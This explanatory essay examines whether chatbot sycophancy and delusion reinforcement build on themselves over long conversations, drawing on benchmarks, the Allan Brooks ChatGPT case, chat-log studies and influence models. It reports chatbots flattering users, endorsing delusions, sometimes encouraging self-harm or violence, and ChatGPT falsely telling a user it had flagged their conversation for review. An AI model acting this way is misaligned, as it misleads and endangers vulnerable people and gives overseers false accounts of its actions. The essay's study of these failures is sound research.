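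When the models in these conversations had no assigned side, their opinions settled at a level typical of the model and stayed there, rather than simply becoming more extreme. A chatbot that responds only to model-written text can therefore be quite stable, though its developer might not choose the state it settles in.

When two different models talked, their final replies were on average 24 percent closer together than when each talked to itself. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved toward its partner's usual end state, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment on the conversation more often, much as the LLaMA-2 copies had taken on each other's instructions.

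This limits what we can learn from self-talk about conversations with people. A person has different habits from the chatbot and can bring in a new subject, a fact or an objection at any point. The text imbalance in self-talk is also less extreme than it first appears, because each copy receives the other's messages as if they came from a user, so its own turns make up only about half of the conversation. By that measure, the chatbot's share was much higher in the Brooks conversation, at 92 percent.

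Data from real users suggests that such states are rare in ordinary use. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing of Opus 4 and found 1,787 in which the model expressed extreme happiness. In about 4 percent of those, the model explored consciousness and expressed a connection with the user. That is roughly 70 conversations, or about 1 in 3,600 of all those screened. Anthropic screened for expressions of joy, not for the bliss state itself, and most ordinary conversations are probably too short to reach that state.

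The comparison with self-talk may fit some users better than others. A user who mostly agrees with the chatbot, repeats its phrases and asks it to continue is acting much like a second copy of it. Even short messages of this kind could create the same feedback loop.

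## Does flattery build on itself?

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or elevating the user more than the facts warrant. People who worry about long conversations tend to conflate three claims: that sycophancy is common in them, that it increases as they go on, and that a chatbot flatters more because it has already flattered. Only in the third is the chatbot's own text a cause. Sycophancy could be common without increasing if the chatbot flattered as much in its first reply as in its hundredth. It could also increase because the user pressed harder over time, even if the chatbot's earlier replies had no effect.

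### How common is it?

In everyday use, the rate of sycophancy depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to check about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when the user pushed back and 9 percent when the user didn't.

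Flattery seems worse in longer conversations with a trusting user. In the summer of 2025, the AI researcher Sam Paech released Spiral-Bench, which runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. The model Kimi K2 plays a "seeker" who trusts the chatbot and may follow it into delusional thinking but shouldn't lead it there. Paech also instructs Kimi K2 to keep its messages short or medium and not to copy the chatbot's long ones, so the test includes something like the usual text imbalance. GPT-5 then grades the chatbot's replies for behaviors such as pushback, praise and treating a delusion as true. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported scores that August that included 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 87 for GPT-5, where higher is safer.

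Paech also worked on a follow-up that tested ChatGPT through its chat interface. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) took 14 of the opening prompts and had research assistants paste Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand. They also ran the same conversations through the API, the interface for software developers. Two research assistants graded every reply, rating each instance of a behavior from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The table gives the average total of these ratings per reply.

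| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalating the story or emotion | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

Kirgis and colleagues describe GPT-5 in ChatGPT as showing nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. The number of instances is probably lower, because a strong instance counts as 3. The graders also agreed only weakly about what counts as sycophancy (a correlation of 0.21 on individual replies). The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is more reliable, because it appeared with every grader.

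GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, although OpenAI offers that API version for evaluating the chat product. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API, but with 14 conversations per version, the difference could be chance. Most researchers test through the API, so their results may not reflect what ordinary users see.

They can also go out of date quickly. In mid-August 2025, the API's chat version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good. By early October the proportions had reversed, under the same model name. (The score of 87 from August presumably belongs to the separate version of GPT-5 that OpenAI sells for general development.)

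Later results are mixed. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to de-escalate. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more often discouraging or preachy. In a longer test that autumn, Sonnet 5 still gave in to most of the false claims.

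### Does it increase as the conversation goes on?

Whether flattery builds on itself depends on the model. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated to a similar degree for the first few turns, but differed sharply in the second half of the conversation. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it increasingly often until near the end. One assistant noted that GPT-4o spent five turns calming a manic user and recommending professional help, then began escalating rapidly around turn 7. Another saw GPT-5 abruptly reverse course and urge the user to call a crisis line.

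In some conversations, GPT-5 opened with several replies that reinforced the delusion, then changed direction while those replies were still in its context. This suggests that flattery doesn't have to build on itself. GPT-4o's decline is more consistent with flattery building on itself, but it could also have another explanation. Kimi K2 had instructions to let itself be led, so a flattering reply would have made Kimi K2's next message more extreme, and GPT-4o may have been responding to that message rather than to its own earlier flattery.

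*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for up to 25 turns. In one set of conversations, a simulated user argues for a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. In a second set, the belief is a stereotype about a group of people. The user writes one sentence per turn, choosing from 24 tactics in response to the chatbot's last reply. Each conversation ends when the chatbot asserts the belief as true or reaches turn 25. By turn 25, GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on 65 percent of the false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 on 74 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 92 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 97 percent. For stereotypes, the figures were 20, 21, 55 and 62 percent, in the same order.

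These totals can only rise with length, because a conversation that has ended in surrender stays in the count. A better measure of whether the risk grows is the proportion of the remaining conversations in which the chatbot gave in during each stretch of five turns. Pooling the four models gives the following:

| Turns | Gave in on a false claim | Gave in on a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 42% | 20% |
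| 6–10 | 47% | 14% |
| 11–15 | 23% | 4% |
| 16–20 | 14% | 5% |
| 21–25 | 13% | 3% |

(The first 42 percent includes a few questions that the model got wrong before any pressure.)

These rates fell after turn 10, though we might expect them to climb if each reply made the next one more sycophantic. The fall doesn't prove that pressure becomes less effective, because the conversations that lasted that long were the ones in which the chatbot was least likely to give in. The risk could have grown within each conversation even as the overall rate fell, because the easier cases had already dropped out.

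Partial concessions provide a more direct test. Tang and colleagues had a judge model score how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A falling score did not reliably predict a later collapse. Chatbots sometimes partly conceded and then returned to the correct position, especially those that resisted best overall. If flattery built on itself, such recoveries should have been rare.

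The user's messages strongly affected whether the chatbot held its position. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 50 percent of the false claims within five turns when the simulated user adapted to its replies, but on only 20 percent when the user followed a fixed script. Emotional appeals weakened the chatbot's position 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 26 percent for other kinds of argument. The user wrote one sentence at a time in all these conversations, so the chatbot presumably wrote most of the text whether it held firm or not.

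When models gave in, they usually still had the right answer. Among the models whose written reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position appeared in that reasoning in 50 to 89 percent of collapses, depending on the model and the kind of belief. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

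### What a chat history does to advice

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversation histories instead of simulated pressure. For two weeks, 38 American students asked the study's chatbot their ordinary questions. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's questions and its answers in one continuous conversation. On average, students asked 90 questions each, and their conversations ran to about 34,000 tokens.

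The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, each ending in some version of "Was I wrong?". They adapted the requests from posts on a Reddit forum where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human raters about 82 percent of the time.

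Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile (notes about the student that a model had extracted from the conversation). The table gives the rate without history and the change from that rate in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
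| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

For three of the five models, a condensed profile raised sycophancy far more than the entire conversation it came from. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the amount of text drives flattery. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the student. Telling a chatbot to tailor its advice to someone may lead it to side with them.

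The full conversations included both the students' questions and the chatbot's replies, and no version left out either one, so the study can't show whether the replies contributed to the rise. For four of the five models, a different model had written those replies. The replies were also mostly answers to everyday questions, so even a version that isolated them would have tested the effect of a chatbot's text in general rather than its flattery in particular.

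One comparison suggests that the students' own words weren't essential. The researchers also filled the context with unrelated conversations, about facts and writing tasks, in which ChatGPT had generated both sides. At the same length as the students' histories, this text raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, compared with 4, 12 and 25 for the students' real conversations. For the first two models, most or all of the effect of a real history may come from having a long chat in the context, whoever it was with. This could be length degradation, in which the model loses some of its ability to notice the fault in a user's story, or the model may be continuing the helpful tone of the earlier replies. Llama's figures are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude the gibberish it produced with more than half of the artificial histories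 and 38 percent of the real ones.

Mirroring of political views, by contrast, depended on what the history revealed. The students rated how well explanations of ten policy topics matched their own politics. Having a history made no overall difference to these ratings, and the match improved only when the model had correctly worked out a student's views. A long history that revealed nothing about politics had little influence.

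### Putting a new model into an old conversation

If earlier flattery causes later flattery, even a model that would have been frank from the start should be less likely to be frank after a series of flattering replies. In a test from December 2025, Anthropic gave newer models older Claude conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which may have been sycophantic. The newer models wrote the next reply as if the earlier ones were their own. Anthropic compares the task to steering a ship that is already moving.

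In conversations that already contained flattering replies, Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 did so 16.5 percent of the time, and Haiku 4.5 37 percent. Yet in fresh simulated conversations, all three had scored 70 to 85 percent lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. The contrast suggests that earlier flattery carries over into later replies, even in a model that rarely starts flattering unprompted.

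This falls short of proof because the test had no comparison in which neutral replies replaced the old ones. The users' messages may also have influenced the new replies, since users who have enjoyed many compliments may openly ask for more. Anthropic also chose a broad set of conversations without checking that the old replies were inappropriate, so some may have needed little correction.

Other results from the same method show that models don't always continue the behavior in earlier replies. In conversations about suicide and self-harm that older models had sometimes handled badly, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time and Opus 4.1 36 percent. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, in a test that started from conversations where earlier Claude models had flattered the user. Training seems to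 have a large effect on how strongly earlier flattery carries over. Anthropic thinks Haiku 4.5 did best in the December test because its training had emphasized pushback, sometimes to the point of annoying people.

Real logs provide another kind of estimate of how far a chatbot influences itself, which a later section covers.

### A spiral without any imbalance

Flattery can also build up through the person. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a perfectly rational user who talks with a chatbot for 100 rounds. A Bayesian is someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose this user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous, and starts at 50 percent. Vaccines are in fact safe. Each piece of evidence points to safety with probability 0.6 if they are safe and 0.4 if they are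 dangerous. One round might go like this:

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random according to how strongly she believes it. At 50 percent, she is equally likely to say either thing. Here she says that vaccines are dangerous.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Both happen to point to safety.
3. With probability π, the chatbot tries to please her by reporting evidence of danger, which in this case it has to invent. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. Suppose it tries to please her.
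4. She assumes the report is honest. Evidence of danger is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so she multiplies her odds by 1.5. They go from 1 to 1.5, and her belief that vaccines are dangerous goes from 50 to 60 percent.

In the next round she is more likely to say that vaccines are dangerous, so a chatbot that wants to please her is more likely to report evidence of danger. If b is her current belief that they are dangerous, the probability that the next report supports danger is

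π × b + (1 − π) × 0.4

With π at 0.8, this is 48 percent at the start, 56 percent once her belief reaches 60 percent, and 80 percent once it reaches 90 percent. If the first few reports happen to favor safety, the chatbot helps her toward the truth through the same loop.

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as the user becoming at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. That takes 12 more reports of danger than of safety, since 1.5¹² is about 130. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π. Spirals were very rare with an honest chatbot (π = 0), with a calculated rate below 0.8 percent. With a chatbot that always tried to please (π = 1), half of the conversations ended in one. Under the same rules, the calculated chance of ever reaching 99 percent is about 31 percent at π = 0.5 and 44 percent at π = 0.8, and the rates within 100 rounds must be somewhat lower.

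A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a flattering one at every level of π above zero. False information therefore causes some of the spirals, and the feedback between user and chatbot causes more.

Two remedies helped only partly. The first restricted the chatbot to true evidence but let it choose what to report. When vaccines are safe, at least one of two true pieces of evidence points to danger 64 percent of the time, so the chatbot can usually find something that pleases a worried user. The second made the user aware that the chatbot might flatter her, and she estimated π as she went along. She was much harder to mislead, but spirals remained more common than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery became so obvious that she learned to discount it.

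In this model, the user states one opinion per round and the chatbot supplies one piece of evidence, so a spiral doesn't require either side to write more than the other. The chatbot responds only to what the user has just said, not to its own earlier replies, and its tendency to please stays at π throughout. But the user's belief changes, which makes the chatbot's flattery point more and more consistently in one direction.

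The simulation shows that this loop can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Real users bring in evidence from elsewhere, talk to other people and may stop long before round 100. They may also be less careful than the ideal user. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that π is between 50 and 70 percent as a rough guide to real chatbots, but it comes from tests in which a user challenges an answer, a different situation from the one simulated.

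The imbalance could still speed up a spiral of this kind. If each reply contained four independent pieces of evidence instead of one, three pleasing replies could have the same effect as twelve. Using four times as many words to present the same piece of evidence would have no extra effect on a perfectly rational reader, though the added length might well impress real people.

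## What happened in conversations that ended in delusion?

Some people who went through a delusional spiral have given their chat logs to journalists and researchers. Simulations can show that such a spiral is possible, but these logs record real cases. Unlike most experiments, they involve real users, conversations that run for weeks, and serious harm. They are weaker evidence about causes because nobody controlled what either side wrote.

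### Three weeks with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT became the best-known case through Hill and Freedman's August 2025 article in The New York Times. ChatGPT wrote roughly 11 words for every one of his, and the conversation took about 300 hours over 21 days. Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) gives a detailed sequence of events and dates the conversation from May 6 to May 24, 2025, which is 19 days rather than 21.

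It began when Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son. That night he asked ChatGPT about the number and remarked that mathematics seemed too flat for a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Brooks wondered whether numbers might change over time, and within 36 messages of his first question about pi, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil". He asked whether he sounded delusional, and it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he said he hadn't finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci's lack of formal education.

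Within two days, ChatGPT had guided Brooks through running code he didn't understand and suggested that he patent the theory, which it named chronoarithmics. It then claimed that the theory could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. On May 15, at its urging, he sent warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. Two days later, ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began looking for agents among the parents at his son's school. Near the end, ChatGPT claimed to have decoded a radio signal from deep space.

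Brooks had doubts throughout. By the Times's count, he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his ideas were real, and it reassured him every time. On May 13, he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation, and it replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real". When his brother said he seemed manic, ChatGPT wrote a long message that included a section on why he wasn't having delusions of grandeur.

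### A second opinion from another chatbot

Brooks asked Google's Gemini about his theory twice and got very different answers. The first time, while he still largely believed in the theory, Gemini replied that if it were viable, he would be a genius almost without precedent. On May 24, after dozens of scientists had ignored his messages about aliens, he opened a new chat and described the discovery as a neutral hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

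The wording of Brooks's question may have mattered more than the absence of a long history of flattery in the new chat. Gemini hadn't taken part in the long conversation the first time either, and it still encouraged him. Brooks himself thought his first questions had been leading. However, two chats are too few to rule out chance.

For the next half hour, Brooks copied each chatbot's messages to the other. ChatGPT defended the theory at first, then admitted that it was false, even though it had written more than a million words by then and its context still held as many of its recent replies as would fit. Gemini's specific objections changed ChatGPT's position after fifty requests for reassurance had not. This fits the finding in *Jagged Judges* that chatbots keep changing their verdicts when given new arguments, but not when a challenge is simply repeated.

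ChatGPT's confession may also have been more flattery. By then Brooks wanted it to admit it had deceived him, and it did so lavishly, writing documents with titles such as "gaslighting log".

Other spirals ended because of something outside the conversation. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes a man named James who spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He recognized his own situation while reading the Times article about Brooks. Joe Alary believed for months that he was close to a unified theory of physics. According to Milton, he learned he was wrong when programmers he hired found that his work was meaningless code. These stories come only from people who got out, so we can't tell from them how often outside information fails to end a spiral.

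Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that the company designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. OpenAI called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". A California court has since grouped several similar cases into one proceeding.

### Did the flattery need a million words?

The flattery began almost at once. By the 36th message, ChatGPT had sent about 18 replies, or roughly 3,600 words at its average reply length, which is less than half a percent of what it eventually wrote. A very long context can't explain flattery that appeared so early. The chatbot's share of the text is harder to rule out as a cause, because that share was already close to its final level.

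The model is another likely cause. About a week before Brooks's first question, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The version that remained was evidently still prone to flattery.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analyzed the full transcript with Brooks's permission. Milton reports that Adler applied OpenAI's safety classifiers to one conversation of more than 200 messages, and that they flagged 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91 percent for flattering him as unique. Rates this high leave little room for an increase, but an average over one conversation can't show whether the flattery grew. There is also no comparison with an ordinary conversation, in which a chatbot may have good reason to agree with most of what a user says.

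In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) also found that ChatGPT kept inventing things after its confession. Brooks asked it to report to OpenAI what had happened. It replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, and a few hours later it said again that several critical flags were in place. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't flag conversations for review. So ChatGPT had dropped one false story but was still telling Brooks what he wanted to hear. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

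### Nineteen chat logs

Brooks's case might be unusual, so larger collections of chat logs are useful. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Of the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81 percent were with GPT-4o.

About half of the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Some users thought they had supernatural powers or that someone was watching them. One came to believe he had invented faster-than-light travel, and another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

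Most of the conversations were not especially long, with a median of 14 messages, compared with 8 in the everyday conversations of ThoughtTrace. The average was about 82 and the longest had 5,067, so a minority of very long conversations contained most of the text. Many users had hundreds of separate conversations, and some carried a persona from one to the next, which means a spiral can extend well beyond a single conversation.

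Moore and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label every message for 28 kinds of content, which they call codes. It flagged at least one form of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages. To check the labels, the researchers rated 20 messages for each code themselves. For some of the codes, the table gives the average rate per user and how many of the messages Gemini flagged in the check were confirmed by most of the human raters.

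| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Raised themes such as awakening or consciousness | 42% | 13 of 14 |
| Attributed grand significance to the user or the chat | 38% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities it didn't have | 37% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarized the user's own words back to them | 36% | 3 of 9 |
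| Endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |

The figures for encouragement and sentience look fairly solid, but the one for grand significance does not. If people would reject the same proportion of flagged messages throughout the logs, the true rate would be closer to 12 percent than 38. Thirteen messages are too few for a firm correction, and the human raters themselves often disagreed about this code. Across all codes, agreement between Gemini and the human majority was moderate, with a kappa of 0.57. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect.)

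The 70 percent figure for sycophancy also covers more than unwarranted praise. It includes any encouragement and any unrequested summary of what the user said, both of which are common in harmless chats. Since the researchers didn't label conversations from people who came to no harm, we can't tell how far these logs differ from normal use.

The researchers read all of the messages flagged as suicidal or violent and confirmed 69 in which users expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 in which they expressed violent ones. The chatbot responded to the suicidal messages by discouraging self-harm or suggesting outside help in 56 percent of cases, and by encouraging or enabling self-harm in about 10 percent. It responded to the violent messages by encouraging violence in a third of cases and discouraging it in a sixth. But only three users had five or more suicidal messages, and only two had five or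 more violent ones, so these rates describe a handful of people.

The sample is self-selected too. Many participants came from the Human Line, a support group that Brooks helped found, and all agreed to share their logs. The logs can show how some spirals unfold, but not how common they are or who is at risk.

### What the longest conversations had in common

Moore and colleagues also tested which messages went with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted this equation:

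log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

e^β₁ is the ratio of the number of messages remaining after a message with the code to the number remaining after one without it, at the same relative point in a conversation. The ratio was above 2 when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, claimed abilities it didn't have, or attributed grand significance to the user.

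The equation shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but it can't establish that romantic talk keeps people chatting. At the same relative point in two conversations, the one with more messages left is the longer one. Halfway through a 100-message conversation, 50 messages remain, and halfway through a 200-message conversation, 100 remain. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance could prolong a conversation or could develop because the conversation is already long.

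A few heavy users could also account for much of the pattern. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in about 45,000 messages. If chatbots wrote half of all the messages, those were 23 percent of their total, but the average rate per user was only 9 percent, so romantic messages must have been concentrated in the largest logs.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Here too, the baseline is all the logs, including chats with no romantic content, so some of the increase reflects the kind of conversation rather than a response to one message. In a separate study, several of the same researchers modeled who influenced whom in these logs.

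### Giving the same transcripts to other models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a transcript full of delusion is enough to make a chatbot go along with it. If so, any model should continue the transcript in much the same way. From the logs of 18 of the users, the researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages that clearly showed one of 16 behaviors, most of them harmful. They gave each model the original excerpt up to each user message and had it write the next reply. They scored that reply but did not add it to the transcript, so later replies still followed the original chatbot's words.

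The table shows the percentage of replies with two of the behaviors, each measured on the excerpts chosen for it.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85% | 81% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, answering again | 37% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% |

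All the models did better than the original chatbot, but that baseline is too low because the researchers had picked the excerpts for its bad replies. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies whose model could be identified, also did much better when it answered again. Selecting the worst cases would produce some of that improvement by itself. The test also left out memories and system prompts that ChatGPT may have had in the original conversations. GPT-4o's new replies are therefore a fairer baseline. Compared with them, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, and GPT-5.4 did far better.

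All of these models read the same text, with the same share written by a chatbot, yet they endorsed delusions in 1 to 62 percent of replies, so the imbalance can't explain the differences between them. It could still make a susceptible model endorse delusions more often, but the test couldn't show this because it didn't vary the imbalance.

The researchers varied conversation length by putting earlier messages from the same conversation before the excerpts and testing GPT-5.4 again. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of replies without the extra messages and 41.1 percent with 350 of them. The added messages came from both speakers, so the chatbot's share of the text probably stayed about the same and is unlikely to explain the increase.

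To separate length from content, the researchers also accounted for how often the chatbot had shown the same behavior earlier in the conversation. For each additional 100 messages, the share of delusional replies was still about 4 percentage points higher, and the share expressing a bond with the user was about 6 points higher. The share of sycophantic replies showed no clear change.

This suggests that length does some harm beyond the chatbot's own bad example. But the added messages also contained the user's beliefs and the story the user and chatbot had built together, which a count of the chatbot's behavior would miss. Replacing those messages with harmless text of the same length would better test the effect of length alone.

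Neither study of these logs reports how much text each speaker wrote. Messages in the excerpts average about 140 words across both speakers, compared with about 109 in the Brooks conversation. Average message length is therefore roughly similar, but the ratio of chatbot text to user text could be quite different.

### What clinicians and OpenAI have reported

The clinical literature offers little evidence on the imbalance. In 2025, Pierre and colleagues published a single case of new-onset psychosis associated with a chatbot. In 2026, Olsen and colleagues reported 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, based on psychiatrists' notes from a large psychiatric service. Neither team analyzed the patients' transcripts, as Moore and colleagues point out, so their papers can't show whether the chatbot's text contributed.

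OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Michigan Public calculates that this would be about 560,000 of 800 million users. Many of them might have had these symptoms without a chatbot, so the figure is not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) also acknowledges that safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but gives an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI published no measurements with this statement and didn't separate the effect of length from that of the messages' content, so the statement is better evidence that the problem exists than of what causes it.

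OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so it isn't clear how often the model still fails. The results also did not cover delusions.

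The improvement came partly from training ChatGPT to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation when judging a later request. A long history can therefore make a chatbot safer if the model has learned to treat it as evidence about the user's state of mind.

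## Who influenced whom in those conversations?

In the harmful chat logs, users and chatbots both endorsed delusions, but totals alone can't show who was leading whom. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of the messages to investigate this. They studied nearly the same logs, with 390,447 messages from the 19 people. A language model had labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages and users in 15.3 percent of theirs.

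The study separates four paths of influence. A delusional message from the user can affect the chatbot's next message, and one from the chatbot can affect the user's. Each speaker's messages can also affect that speaker's own later ones, which in the chatbot's case is self-conditioning.

### An influence that builds up and fades

Each path has a hidden quantity, its influence, which starts at zero in every conversation. A delusional message adds 1 to it. The influence then shrinks by a fixed fraction every time the speaker on the receiving end takes a turn. In symbols, the influence z at turn t is

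z_t = e^(−λ) × (z_(t−1) + u_t)

where u_t is the number of delusional messages that have arrived on that path since the receiving speaker's last turn, and λ sets how fast the influence fades. Its half-life is ln 2 / λ turns. For the chatbot's next message,

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁ × (influence from the user) + β₂ × (influence from the chatbot itself)

Here α is the starting level, and each β is the strength of a path. Both can differ from person to person. A matching equation covers the user's next message. The model works like the sum of evidence described earlier, except that old evidence fades.

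The table gives the estimates. The fourth column uses them to show, for a person with average values, how much one delusional message raises the chance that the next message from the party being influenced is also delusional. The last column gives the average influence across the actual logs, in log-odds.

| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life (turns) | Chance of a delusional message | Average influence |
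|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 7% to 21% | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 5% to 8% | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 7% to 17% | 1.09 |
| User to itself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 5% to 10% | 0.39 |

The user's strength of 5.68 is misleading by itself because, in this model, influence fades once before it has any effect, and on this path only 22 percent remains. A delusional message from the user therefore adds about 1.26 to the log-odds of the chatbot's next reply, only a third more than the 0.95 that the chatbot's own previous reply adds. One turn later, the user's message adds 0.28 and the chatbot's adds 0.72.

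### How a run of delusional replies adds up

Suppose a chatbot makes several delusional replies in a row while the user endorses nothing. The influence has a half-life of 2.52 turns, so 76 percent of it carries over from one turn to the next.

1. After one delusional reply, the influence is 0.76 × 1 = 0.76. Multiplying by 1.25 gives 0.95, which is added to the log-odds.
2. After a second, the influence is 0.76 × (0.76 + 1) = 1.34, which adds 1.67.
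3. After a third, it is 0.76 × (1.34 + 1) = 1.78, which adds 2.22.

| Delusional replies in a row | Added to the log-odds | Chance that the next reply is delusional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 29% |
| 3 | 2.22 | 41% |
| 5 | 2.95 | 59% |
| 10 | 3.70 | 76% |
| Unlimited | 3.95 | 80% |

The influence levels off because the amount lost each turn eventually equals the amount a new delusional reply adds. If the user also endorses the delusion in every message, that adds up to 1.61 more, and the chance rises to 95 percent.

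By the same arithmetic, if the chatbot gives a sober reply after a very long run and the user stays sober too, the chance that the next reply is delusional drops from 80 to 61 percent. It drops to 43 percent after a second sober reply and 30 percent after a third.

Ten replies produce 94 percent of the maximum effect. At the average length of ChatGPT's replies to Allan Brooks, that is about 2,000 words. If the estimates are right, the rest of a million-word conversation has almost no direct influence on the next reply, though an old reply can still affect it through the later replies it led to. However, Mehta and colleagues assumed that influence fades exponentially, which would make it hard to detect a weak effect that lasted for thousands of turns.

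### Is the chatbot its own strongest influence?

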